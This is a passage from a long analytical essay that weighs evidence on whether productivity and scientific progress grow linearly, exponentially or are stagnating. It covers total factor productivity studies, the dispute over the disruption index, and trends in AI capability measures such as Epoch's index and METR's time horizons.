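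The breaks are also open to criticism because a line with movable bends can fit almost any curve, including an exponential one. Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon compared the two models more evenly in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They used American data from 1890 to 2022, left out most of the war years, and started by giving the exponential model a 90 percent probability. For each year, they calculated how probable the actual result was under each model's forecast from ten years earlier, and shifted weight towards the model that had done better. They damped these shifts so that a few noisy years could not decide the outcome.

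The weight on the linear model stayed near its initial 10 percent until the 1970s, then climbed to nearly 100 percent by 2022. The early data did not distinguish the models because growth was slow and the acceleration of the 1930s made a bent line look like an exponential curve. The linear model still performed better when Jones and colleagues allowed it only one break and the exponential model two.

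Another possible weakness is that the comparison scores models on how well they predict the size of random fluctuations as well as the trend. This favors the linear model, because yearly changes in American TFP have stayed about equally variable in absolute terms. Jones and colleagues therefore also compared the central forecasts alone. The average squared error was 0.068 for the linear model and 0.158 for the exponential model, so the linear model's advantage doesn't come only from the fluctuations.

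Professional forecasters also seem to expect roughly linear growth. Jones and colleagues converted ten-year productivity forecasts from 1992 to 2022 into TFP forecasts and found that they matched the linear model much better than the exponential one. When the professional forecasts differed from the linear model, the model was closer to the eventual outcome. Forecasts by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers also matched the linear model, except for a run of optimistic ones published between 2017 and 2021.

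The linear model forecast better in 22 of the 23 countries. The table of errors shows that the exception was Greece, although the text names Ireland. Taiwan's rapid growth was also close to linear, but China's record was inconclusive.

The comparison covers only two models, and Jones and colleagues say they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. The abstract of their July 2026 version, where they call American growth "conditionally additive", is also more cautious than the February draft. So the evidence against steady exponential growth in TFP is stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line.

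### Why new ideas might add instead of multiply

The linear and exponential models differ most in what they imply about the value of past discoveries. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, every later gain would have built on the higher level, and output per hour today would be about twice as high, which he finds implausible. Under linear growth, GDP would be only about 15 percent higher.

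Philippon also rejects as too weak the usual defence of exponential growth, that old ideas help produce new ones. A microscope may help researchers find new molecules that improve health, but the chain ends there. For exponential growth, the molecules would have to help people build better microscopes, and so on. He says Moore's law may come close to such a loop, but he struggles to find examples outside computer manufacturing.

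Even so, a constant yearly gain is puzzling when the number of researchers keeps growing. In February, Jones and colleagues wrote that their results suggest β is close to 1 in the idea production function. But with β at 1, the yearly gain stays constant only if effective research effort does too. No fixed value of β can reconcile exponentially growing effort with linearly growing knowledge. Rescher's law can, because under it the effort needed for each further step grows exponentially. Philippon mentions this solution in a footnote, noting that TFP grows linearly if it is the logarithm of an exponentially growing stock of ideas.

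### Productivity is not science

Some TFP growth doesn't come from discoveries, and the series that Philippon found to be linear include the effects of better education. When he removed those effects, the estimated yearly gain fell by about 40 percent between 1947 and 2019, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a constant gain. He also cites research finding that fairer access to skilled jobs, especially for women and Black men, explains 20 to 40 percent of the growth in output per hour over about sixty years. Linear TFP growth may therefore reflect both slowing technological progress and social improvements that can't continue indefinitely.

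The break in 1933 is also weak evidence of what scientists were discovering at the time. The boom of the 1930s came from electricity and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention, so the break shows when those technologies spread through the economy.

Productivity growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to the supply of inventions. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied American companies over four decades. They found a fairly steady relationship between growth in a company's patents and growth in its output per worker, while the part of company growth that patents don't explain declined. But patent counts measure volume, so this finding doesn't show that the inventions remained equally important.

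## The case that progress has stagnated, and the dispute over disruptive papers

People who think progress has stagnated often start from the same American productivity slowdown that Philippon attributes to linear growth. They take it as a sign that major advances have become rarer.

In *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen argued that the United States grew quickly because it had easy gains, or "low-hanging fruit", from free land, bright children with little schooling, and powerful new technologies that had yet to spread. As these ran down, he argued, median family income growth slowed sharply from about 1973. Land and schooling have little to do with discovery, so incomes could stagnate for those reasons even if science advanced steadily. Cowen also expected a recovery, and wrote in the book's subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better".

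### Gordon's great inventions

Gordon puts more weight on technology. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed daily life more than anything before or since. In that century most American households got electric light, running water, a telephone and a car. Many of these changes could happen only once. A household that has stopped carrying water from a well can't save that labour again. Airliners fly no faster than they did around 1960. Computers and the internet brought a second burst of growth, but in Gordon's account it was narrower and lasted only about ten years.

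| Period | TFP growth per year (Gordon) | Average yearly gain, with the 1920 level set to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 3.1 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 1.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 3.2 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 1.3 |

The last column converts Gordon's percentages into absolute gains, because linear progress would also produce a falling percentage. The yearly gain halved after 1970, returned to its earlier level for a decade and then fell again. Gordon's figures therefore show stagnation in the strict sense, except in the years around 2000.

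Philippon's series rises by a roughly constant amount over much of the same period. One likely reason for the difference is that Gordon separates education from TFP, while Philippon's main series includes it. Gordon's first period also contains the unusually fast growth of the 1930s and 1940s, which makes later growth look worse. So whether American productivity has grown linearly or stagnated depends partly on the starting date and on whether better schooling counts as progress.

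Critics of Gordon often object that economic statistics miss much of the value of recent inventions, such as free online services. He replies that the statistics missed even more of the value of earlier inventions. A family's first indoor toilet, for example, was worth far more to them than its price. If the error was larger before 1970, correcting it would make the slowdown steeper.

Cowen and Southwood (2019) examined whether the economic slowdown extended to science itself. They found signs of it in productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's law, and suggested that growth might not recover without a new general purpose technology. But most of these measures record the effects of research, often years later, and several slowed only in percentage terms or per researcher, as in Bloom and colleagues' estimates of research productivity. The review is therefore better evidence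 for a rise in the effort progress requires than for a fall in what science as a whole produces each year.

### Why discovery might have slowed

The simplest explanation is that researchers made the easy discoveries first, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and new fields have not opened quickly enough to replace the old ones. This could happen even if nothing had gone wrong in universities.

Another explanation is the "burden of knowledge", a theory from the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones or Callum Jones mentioned above). As knowledge accumulates, a newcomer has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Newcomers can train for longer, which shortens their working lives, or learn a narrower speciality, which forces them to work in teams. In a 2009 study of American patents, Jones found that inventors were starting later, working in larger teams and changing fields less often.

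Jones also found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and did not make up for the delay by being more productive when older. For a researcher who retires at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 would shorten a career from 42 years to 34, or by about a fifth.

Other people blame institutions. Reviewers may reject unorthodox work, funders may prefer safe projects, and universities may reward the number of papers instead of their quality. These claims are plausible but hard to test, because institutions changed at the same time as other things that could affect progress.

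Cui and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that the United States slowed the renewal of ideas when it ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. They compared American papers with British ones and found that the Americans shifted towards citing older work. Larrègue and Gingras reply in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) that the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in just two years, 1998 and 1999. They also point out that the average age of references has been rising for a century. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that retirement rules matter, though they still may.

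AI could help most directly with the burden of knowledge. Once a model has learned a field's literature, it can be copied without years of new training, and a single system can cover several specialities. AI could also add the research effort that harder discoveries require, though it can't restore the easy ones. It would help least with institutional problems, because people choose the rules for grants and promotions. By making papers easier to write, it could even worsen a system that rewards publishing too much.

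Which explanation is right also affects estimates of β, the exponent for how quickly progress gets harder. If researchers need longer training as knowledge grows, each of them contributes less, and an economist who counts researchers will measure a higher β. Part of that higher β would then come from the limits of human learning, and AI systems without those limits might face a lower β than the historical record implies. If instead the easy discoveries have run out, AI would face the same β as people did. The productivity figures alone can't separate these two cases.

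### The disruption index

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in *Nature* by Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), is the best-known evidence for a slowdown in science itself. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their main results for papers come from 25 million in the Web of Science database, dated 1945 to 2010, and they checked those results against 20 million papers from four other sources.

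They wanted to know whether new work replaces what came before or builds on it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later researchers should cite it without citing the papers in its reference list. If it strengthens them, later researchers should cite both. The disruption index, also called the CD index, turns this idea into a number:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here *F* is the number of later papers citing the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number citing both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number citing at least one of its references but not the paper. Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication.

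Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite it and at least one of its references, and twelve cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1.

An important paper can have a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced rival models that later researchers had no reason to cite. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Park and colleagues call both papers important, and both led to Nobel prizes.

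They found large falls in every broad field:

| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 |
| Papers in the physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 |
| Patents on drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 |
| Patents on computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 |

Most of the fall came early in each series. The average also fell among Nobel-winning papers and papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, so an influx of weak papers into minor journals can't be the whole explanation.

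Park and colleagues looked for the same trend in language. In the titles of papers and patents, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "use". The share of distinct words also fell, by 76.5 to 88 percent in paper titles and by 32.5 to 81 percent in patent titles, depending on the field. The fall in distinct words is hard to interpret, because any growing collection of titles repeats more words, even if its writers are as original as before. This problem affects the change in verbs less, but fashions in titles could also explain that change.

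Park and colleagues doubted the low-hanging-fruit explanation because the fall looked so similar across fields, and physics and sociology were unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. They thought a narrowing of attention was a more likely cause, since researchers increasingly cite their own work, older work and the same few famous papers. But a fault common to all the data would also produce a similar fall in every field.

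### The missing references

If a paper has no references, no later paper can cite them, so *B* and *R* are both zero. The index becomes *F* / *F*, which is 1 for any paper with at least one citation. In the example above, if the database were missing the paper's reference list, all eight later papers that cite the paper would count towards *F*, and the score would rise from 0.2 to 1.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such cases produced most of the decline. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original study's data. A bug in the plotting software had removed these from the original charts of the score distribution, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues took them out, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank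 substantially for patents.

They then inspected the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors became less common over time, so better record-keeping would look like falling disruption.

The original study adjusted for the number of references, but with a formula that assumed each extra reference changed the score by the same amount. The score jumps to 1 when a paper has no references, which breaks that assumption. Holst and colleagues added a separate term for papers without references. In SciSciNet, a free database of about 40 million papers, the estimated decline since the 1940s then shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For patents, it shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

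*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted it. Its title says only that the errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, went further in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, saying that correcting the errors removes "almost the entire decline". He added that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

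Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. According to an account from their side, published by the business school INSEAD, they reran the analysis with the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a large decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports that, with the critics' extra term, scores in the original study's data fell by 0.082 for Web of Science papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

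They also objected to SciSciNet. About 20 percent of the papers in the critics' sample that they could match to another database were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, 1.5 million books and proceedings, and 254,000 reviews of products and artistic works. Simple searches also found 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such items usually have no references, so they score 1 if anyone cites them. Their share of the sample fell from 40 percent in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010, which could by itself create the trend that the critics attributed to missing references.

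The critics' hand check has a related weakness, because its 100 papers came from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of them in Web of Science, which had recorded references for 45, and the original study had excluded the other three. Web of Science therefore records many references that SciSciNet misses. But the hand check doesn't measure how many of the papers that Web of Science lists without references actually have them, which matters more for the original result.

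Park and colleagues say they deliberately kept papers without references because some founding papers had nothing to cite. They give the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement as an example. Such papers exist, but that can't justify counting a paper as a scientific breakthrough because its reference list was lost.

The two sides also disagree about a simulation. The original study shuffled citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received, and found that real papers were less disruptive than the shuffled ones by a widening margin. Holst and colleagues plotted the averages and found that disruption declined almost identically in the shuffled data, where no real change in science could have caused it. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling leaves *R* nearly unchanged, so the curves were bound to look alike. When they dropped *R* from the formula,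 the real scores still fell and the shuffled ones stayed flat. But shuffling also breaks up most cases in which a later paper cites both a work and its references. Without *R*, most shuffled papers would therefore score near 1 in every year, so their flat line is weak evidence.

The critics' objections to the Web of Science result are still disputed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says his team reconstructed the original analysis of that database although access to it is restricted, while Funk says they did so improperly.

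For patents, though, both sides estimate a decline of about 0.16 after the correction, less than half the 0.37 from the original model. For papers, the corrected estimates are declines of 0.04 and 0.082. Both are far below the uncorrected decline of 0.36 in the physical sciences, although the corrected figures also adjust for other changes.

Park and colleagues call a difference of 0.082 large because it is close to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate, and because it would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. Both comparisons depend on how tightly most scores cluster around zero. With more than 20 million papers, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of a large decline. The index probably did decline, especially for patents, but the original graphs greatly exaggerated how much.

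### Citation inflation and the other studies

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that growth in the literature also distorts the index, which falls because there are more papers to cite and reference lists get longer. In the example above, if the number of later papers citing only the references rose from 12 to 72 and nothing else changed, the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and thought disruption might even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

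The original authors had tried several adjustments for this and still found a decline. They have since helped compile *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a list of 105 studies on the question, most of which report falling disruption. Wu, Wu and colleagues object that Petersen and colleagues' sample starts in 1995, after the steepest fall, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references.

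The 2023 paper's three authors are among the five people who compiled the list, so the list is not an independent review. The compilers found most of the studies by searching for work that cites one of four earlier papers, two of which had Funk as an author. The 105 studies also include their own reply to Holst and colleagues. Many of the others apply versions of the same index to a few overlapping databases, so a flaw in the index or the records could affect dozens of them.

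Studies that don't use citations are a more useful check. Wu and colleagues describe a text analysis of American patents in which average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. They also include studies of cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Woodblock prints are of doubtful relevance to physics, and studies of products may have their own version of the missing-reference problem. The first phones in a dataset have no recorded predecessors to resemble, so they may look more disruptive than later ones.

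The list also includes exceptions. Disruption rose in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research, and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008. Wu and colleagues argue that a data fault alone wouldn't produce such a varied pattern. Their argument counts against the claim that the whole trend is an error, but it doesn't show how much of the average decline is real.

### Whether disruption measures progress

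Even an accurate record of disruption might be a poor record of progress. In *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that science advances mostly by adding to and refining existing knowledge. Relativity was a revolution, but it kept Newton's mechanics as a special case that engineers still use. They cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning work, which found that virtually all built on earlier knowledge instead of overthrowing it.

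On this view, falling disruption could be a good sign. Researchers in a mature field may cite older papers alongside new ones because the older papers were right. A high score may only mean that researchers in a fragmented field don't read each other's work, or that a paper has renamed a familiar idea. Newig and colleagues think these problems are worst in the social sciences, where researchers agree less about basic theories. The social sciences also had the largest absolute fall in disruption in the original study.

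The index can produce other odd results. Larrègue and Gingras show that a paper needs very few citations to look disruptive. If two later papers cite it but none of its references, a third cites it along with its references, and no other paper cites those references, it scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. They also ranked countries by the share of their papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. They suggest that the index may partly reflect small research systems, or authors who replace internationally known references with local ones.

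The index can fail for individual papers or countries, as in these examples, and still track a broad trend. But relying on it requires evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, report mixed results from existing tests, with some finding that Nobel-winning papers score highly and others finding them no more disruptive than ordinary papers. They plan to ask immunologists to name revolutionary discoveries and then compare the answers with the papers' scores, but they have published no results.

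### A steady number of disruptive papers

Park and colleagues divided papers with positive disruption scores into four bands and found that the number in each of the three highest bands stayed nearly constant from year to year. They called this the "conservation" of highly disruptive work, though the fields that produced it changed considerably. This finding matters most for the shape of progress, but it got less attention than the falling average.

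Average disruptiveness can fall steeply if the number of highly disruptive papers stays constant while the literature grows. Popular Science's *‘Disruptive’ science is slowing* gives the example of medicine, which published about 16,000 papers in 1945 and more than 510,000 in 2010. If the number of highly disruptive medical papers had stayed the same, their share would have fallen to about one thirty-second of its 1945 level.

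Missing references complicate this finding as well. The highest band includes papers that score exactly 1, many of which may be database errors. If the database gained a steady number of faulty entries each year while the literature grew, those entries would produce both a constant count and a falling average. The two bands below the highest, covering scores from 0.25 to 0.75, were also roughly flat, so the result doesn't rest entirely on the disputed papers, though incomplete reference lists could have inflated some scores in those bands too.

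A later analysis of 41 million papers, which Wu and colleagues include in their list, found the same pattern. It used a different database, OpenAlex, but the same kind of index. Between 1965 and 2020, the share of papers with positive scores fell from nearly 50 percent to under 20 percent, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable.

If each highly disruptive paper adds about as much to knowledge as the last, a constant number per year means linear progress. A constant number is also roughly what Rescher predicted for first-rate results. Because the total number of papers has grown, the same record looks like decline when measured per paper. It would be stagnation in the strict sense only if each highly disruptive paper now added less than earlier ones did. The index can't show whether this is so, because it measures whether later researchers cite a paper without citing its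 references, not how much they learned from it.

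## How a straight line can conceal exponential growth

People who agree on a measure of progress may still disagree about the shape of its growth, because exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Rescher and the growth economists, for example, disagree in this way.

### One law on two scales

In the idea production function, knowledge grows each year by the percentage θ E^λ A^(−β). Suppose that this percentage stays constant while effort grows exponentially. Then E^λ A^(−β) must stay constant too, so A^β has to rise in proportion to E^λ. It follows that A is proportional to E^(λ/β), or in logarithms:

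ln A = (λ/β) ln E + constant

The growth rate of knowledge is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of effort, as Erdil and colleagues show in their survey. If λ/β is 1/2 and effort grows by 4 percent a year, knowledge grows by 2 percent.

Rescher's law, *P* = *k* ln *R* + constant, matches the economists' law if *P* is the logarithm of their *A* and *k* is λ/β. Rescher used the total resources spent so far, *R*, where the economists use current effort, *E*. But when effort grows exponentially, the total settles at a fixed multiple of the current year's effort, so the two logarithms differ only by a constant. Linear progress in *P* therefore describes the same history as exponential growth in *A*.

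If λ is 1, the laws also agree when effort grows unevenly. Erdil and colleagues' solution to the equation then becomes A^β = βθR + constant. Once knowledge is far above its starting level, the constant hardly matters, and ln A again rises in a straight line with ln R. Both laws therefore predict the same slowdown when a budget stops growing. In the earlier example of a field that spends $1 billion a year, yearly progress halved as total spending went from $10 billion to $20 billion. With β at 2, growth in the economists' *A* also halves, from about 5 percent a year to 2.5.

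Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which the measure should eventually grow exponentially when effort does, because their equation suits measures of that kind. If the raw measure *X* doesn't grow that way, its logarithm or exponential might. So if *X* rises in a straight line while effort grows exponentially, it should go into the equation as exp(*X*).

This rule makes the equation fit, but it doesn't determine which quantity matters to people. If *X* is healthy life expectancy, exp(*X*) may suit the equation better, but patients still gain a fixed number of years per decade. However, exp(*X*) is the useful quantity when *X* is the logarithm of the number of calculations a dollar buys.

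### The capability index and the length of tasks

People who track AI use both kinds of scale. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmark tests into its Capabilities Index. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since 2024, reaching 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This rise is close to a straight line on an ordinary graph.

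METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human task time at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

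The two trends are nearly the same. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, 15 points a year is three doublings a year, or one every four months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* finds an even closer match with Anthropic's in-house version of the index, which accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

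The two measures still give very different impressions of any single advance. METR put the horizon at about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months or so later. That update added more hours to the horizon than all previous AI research combined, but the increase was 1.3 doublings, equivalent to six or seven points on the index.

Neither scale is clearly the true one. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but the spacing depends on a statistical assumption about how ability turns into test scores. Human time has a natural unit, but a slightly harder problem can take a person many times as long. Equal multiples of time are not equal steps for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for models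 barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results, METR warns that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In May 2026, it added an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the longest horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

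These errors affect the levels much more than the trend. At a doubling time of four months, cutting the horizons by 30 percent amounts to a delay of about two months. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which is one possible cause of such an error.

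### Slow exponentials over short periods

Slow exponential growth can look like a straight line for decades, even on a linear scale. Both quantities below start at 100. One grows by 1.3 percent a year, compounded, and the other gains a fixed 1.3 points a year.

| Year | Compound growth of 1.3% | Fixed gain of 1.3 points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113.8 | 113.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 129.5 | 126.0 | 3.5 |
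| 30 | 147.3 | 139.0 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 217.1 | 178.0 | 39.1 |
| 90 | 319.8 | 217.0 | 102.8 |

In practice the line and the compound curve are even harder to tell apart, because an analyst would pick the line that fits best. A line that gains 1.58 points a year meets the curve at both ends of the 30 years and never differs from it by more than 2.3 points, or about 2 percent.

The amount of data needed to distinguish compound from linear growth depends on the noise. Under compound growth, the yearly gain rises from 1.3 points to 1.9 over 30 years, so an analyst could look for that rise. Suppose each year's gain also varies randomly, independently of other years, with a standard deviation of one point. The expected rise would then take about 45 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a trend from noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would take about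 56 years. Even after that long, the analyst would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise.

Whether exponential growth can be told apart from a straight line depends on how many doublings the record covers. At 1.3 percent a year, one doubling takes 54 years, so a 30-year record covers little more than half of one. This is why Philippon's linear and exponential models fitted American productivity from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. The time horizon of AI models doubled many times between 2019 and 2025, and METR easily showed that an exponential fits it far better than a straight line.

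### A fast part inside a steady total

A total can also hide a part that is growing fast. Suppose a country's research produces 100 units of progress a year. Ordinary fields supply 99 and never speed up, while a new field supplies 1 and doubles its output every two years.

| Year | New field | Ordinary fields | Total for the year | New field's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |
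| 4 | 4 | 99 | 103 | 4% |
| 8 | 16 | 99 | 115 | 14% |
| 12 | 64 | 99 | 163 | 39% |
| 16 | 256 | 99 | 355 | 72% |

After a little more than 13 years, the new field is progressing faster than all the others combined. A graph of accumulated progress shows the change later because it includes the slow early years. After eight years, it is only about 4 percent above a straight line, and the new field accounts for half the accumulated gain only after almost 19 years.

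The example assumes that progress in one field can be added to progress in another, which is often false. If a drug trial needs 99 days of work with patients and one day of calculation, infinitely fast computers shorten it by one day. Economists call the slow steps weak links, and as long as people still need those steps, the fast part never dominates overall progress.

In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. They argue that weak links keep this rapid improvement from making total growth explode.

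Silicon Continent's *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimate that information technology makes up about 8 percent of American private output but has produced about 45 percent of productivity growth since 1988. Per dollar of output, that is roughly nine times the contribution of everything else. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how statisticians value computers whose quality keeps changing. If it is roughly right, almost half of productivity growth has come from a small, fast-improving sector without making the total grow exponentially faster.

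### Straight segments that add up to a curve

Progress can be linear within each era and exponential across eras. Suppose a measure starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year for 50 years, then 4 points a year for the next 50, then 8 for the 50 after that. It reaches 200, 400 and 800 at the ends of the three periods, exactly matching an exponential that doubles every 50 years, and between those dates it is never more than about 6 percent above that curve. A historian with data from only one period would correctly find a straight line, even though the full 150 years are close to exponential.

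When new techniques arrive at regular intervals, their successive S-curves form an exponential trend overall if each technique raises the ceiling by the same factor, but a straight line if each raises it by the same amount. Kurzweil's sequence from relays to integrated circuits produced exponential growth because each technique improved computing by a large factor. His argument for technology in general therefore needs evidence that later breakthroughs are proportionally as large as earlier ones.

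Analysts of AI now face the same choice between a bend and a step. On a logarithmic scale such as Epoch's index, a steeper line means growth faster than the old exponential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace lasted, the task horizon would double in half the time it used to.

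A sceptic looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it. The blogger thezvi concedes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but argues that unreleased internal models rule out that reading. Outsiders can't check how well the data support a lasting change of slope, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

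### Curves that only look exponential

The opposite mistake is to take the start of an S-curve for an exponential. Suppose three quantities start at 10 and at first double about every two years. The first has a ceiling of 1,000, the second has a ceiling of 10,000, and the third has no ceiling. After six years they reach about 75, 79 and 80. Measurement errors of a few percent would hide the difference, even though the second ceiling is ten times the first.

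METR gives reasons not to fit an S-curve to its time horizons. It had seen no slowdown, and small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. Those are sensible reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling.

The same change can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a success rate or a failure rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The success rate doubled in seven months, while the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the agents' underlying ability grew linearly or exponentially.

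### What a fair test needs

Analysts can get almost any shape of curve by choosing the unit after seeing the data, so they have to choose it beforehand. METR settled on its unit, the horizon, in 2025, so models released since then provide a test outside the original sample. In its 2025 paper, METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April. Extending the seven-month doubling time to February 2026 predicts about 5 hours, while extending a straight line from 2019 predicts about 2 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime, but both forecasts were much too low, and the linear one was further off.

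The unit also has to measure something close to what people want to know. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete at least 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Exponential growth in one unit may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that is hard to check automatically.

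Finally, a test needs to record effort as well as output. Imagine two fields that each gain 10 points a year. One has always had 1,000 researchers, while the other has had to double its staff every 15 years to keep pace. Their graphs of progress are identical, but if both froze their staff numbers, the first could continue as before and the second would slow down. The same applies to AI, where companies greatly increased spending on computing power while Epoch's index climbed. If returns to that spending are logarithmic, the index will keep its slope only if spending keeps growing at the same percentage rate or something else adds to research effort.

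## Whether each researcher discovers less than before

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's growth model, in which research productivity stays constant however many researchers there are. In a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*, they found that research productivity had fallen steeply in almost every case they examined.

### Counting effective researchers

To calculate the effective number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average annual earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while those earnings rise from $50,000 to $100,000, spending quadruples but the effective number of researchers only doubles, from 200 to 400. Bloom and colleagues then divide the yearly percentage growth of the outcome by that number.

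For Moore's law, the 18-fold fall in research productivity amounts to 6.8 percent a year, which means that it halved about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted and how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold fall if they count only semiconductor research, and a 347-fold fall if they count only Intel's. If they measure progress by the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity growth instead of chip density, the fall is between 5-fold and 13-fold. Research productivity declines in every version, but the estimates vary too widely to treat the 18-fold figure as precise.

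For crops, they compared growth in yield per acre with public and private research spending on each crop from 1969 to 2009. They first counted only research on seeds, then added research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

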